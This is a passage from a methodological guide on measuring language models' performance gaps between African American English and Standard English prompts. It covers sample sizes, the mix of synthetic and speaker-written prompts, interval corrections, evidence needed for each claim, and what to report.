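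The tester can avoid this by drawing the shared prompts at random from the same pool as the others. If the pool contains several kinds of task, it is safer to draw some prompts from each kind and calculate a separate correction for each. Paying speakers to rewrite only the prompts that a model failed in synthetic AAE would not give a random sample. Standard versions of the method assume that earlier results don't affect which prompts the tester selects.

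**Other speakers.** Choosing prompts at random doesn't make the writers representative of other speakers. The corrected gap still describes the wording of people like those writers, however many synthetic prompts the tester adds.

A correction calculated for one model may be wrong for a new one. BERT's results on Multi-VALUE's questions in Indian English give a correction of −1.5 points. GPT-4o's results on rule-based AAE already understated its gap, so applying this correction to them would have moved the estimate in the wrong direction. Researchers rarely need to take this risk, since they can run the new model on the same 200 speaker-written prompts.

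A new dialect is harder to handle because there may be no speaker-written prompts for it. Tan and Zrnic (2026), in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, propose using the errors from earlier cases to widen the interval for the new one. They tested this on data from Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots' answers is better. They used a program's predictions of those votes to compute a 90% interval for each of 73 models' win rates, but only 19% of the intervals contained the rate from people's votes. After they widened each interval based on the errors for the other models, all 73 contained that rate.

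The method requires the new case to be *exchangeable* with the earlier ones, meaning that it could just as well have been any of them. If it is, the range of errors in *T* earlier cases contains the new error with a probability of at least (*T* − 1)/(*T* + 1), before allowing for measurement noise. Reaching 90% takes 19 earlier cases. The comparisons of rule-based and speakers' wording described earlier cover three dialects, which would give 50%, and they used different models and tasks. For now, a tester who wants to measure the gap in a new dialect has to collect some prompts from its speakers.

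### How many speaker-written prompts to commission

The number of pairs depends on the smallest gap that the test should detect. For an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no gap, the tester needs about

*n* = 7.85 × *v* / gap²

where the gap is a proportion, such as 0.05 for 5 points. This is a simple form of Miller's formula. According to Chen and colleagues, a very large synthetic set reduces the number by a share of *r*². The table assumes that 15% of prompts change result.

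| Gap to detect | Speaker pairs alone | With synthetic pairs, correlation 0.5 | With synthetic pairs, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 points | 232 | 174 | 84 |
| 5 points | 463 | 347 | 167 |
| 3 points | 1,300 | 975 | 468 |

These numbers assume independent pairs. If each person writes 20 prompts and differences between writers account for 5% of the variation in results, the numbers nearly double under the earlier formula for the effective number of pairs. Recruiting more writers is therefore often better than adding synthetic prompts.

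At the rates used earlier, writing and reviewing a rewrite costs about $6.25. For a 5-point gap and a correlation of 0.5, the synthetic set saves 116 rewrites, or about $725, which may not cover the cost of the extra work. The synthetic set is better value for programming prompts, which fewer people can rewrite, or when it already exists.

Ranking models takes more data because the tester has to compare two gaps, each with its own error. Suppose one model's gap is 7 points and another's is 3, and their gaps on individual prompts have a correlation of 0.3. With 200 pairs, the 95% interval for the 4-point difference runs from about −2 to 10. Detecting that difference reliably takes about 1,000 pairs.

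### The least evidence for each claim

The tester should choose a claim before collecting prompts, because more synthetic data can't make up for the wrong kind of evidence.

| Claim | Least evidence needed | What synthetic prompts can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| A weakness exists | Pairs that pass the meaning check, AAE that speakers recognise, and a clustered interval above zero | Support the claim, although a small gap doesn't clear the model |
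| One model has a larger gap than another | Both models' answers to the same speaker-written pairs, and an interval for the difference between their gaps that excludes zero | Suggest which models to test first |
| The harm has a certain size | Speakers' wording of a random sample of the requests the system receives, from varied writers, plus how often they use AAE with it and what wrong answers cost them | Make an estimate from speakers' prompts more precise |
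| A particular feature causes failures | Pairs that differ only in that feature, a control edit of similar size, and a check on speaker-written prompts with the feature removed | Show that the feature can cause failures, but not how many of the speakers' failures it causes |

### What to report

The list adapts the reporting advice of Miller and of Tuncer and colleagues to dialect tests. Readers need these details to recalculate the gap and judge how far it applies:

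- The source of the prompts, the number for each task, and how the tester chose which ones speakers would rewrite.
- The program or model that made the synthetic prompts, with its version, instructions, settings and random seed, and the share of prompts it changed.
- The number of writers, how many pairs each one wrote, how the tester recruited them, and their instructions.
- The method and results of the meaning check, and the number of pairs dropped from each set.
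- The exact version of each model, the dates of the test, the temperature, and the number of answers per prompt.
- Both scores for every model, the number of pairs right only in SAE and only in AAE, and an interval that allows for pairs by the same writer.
- The speakers' gap, the synthetic gap and the combined estimate side by side, with the correlation between the first two, the weight, and whether the tester fixed that weight in advance.
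- The share of failures on synthetic prompts that don't occur in the speakers' wording.
- Every model and comparison tested, including those without a clear result, and any correction for their number.
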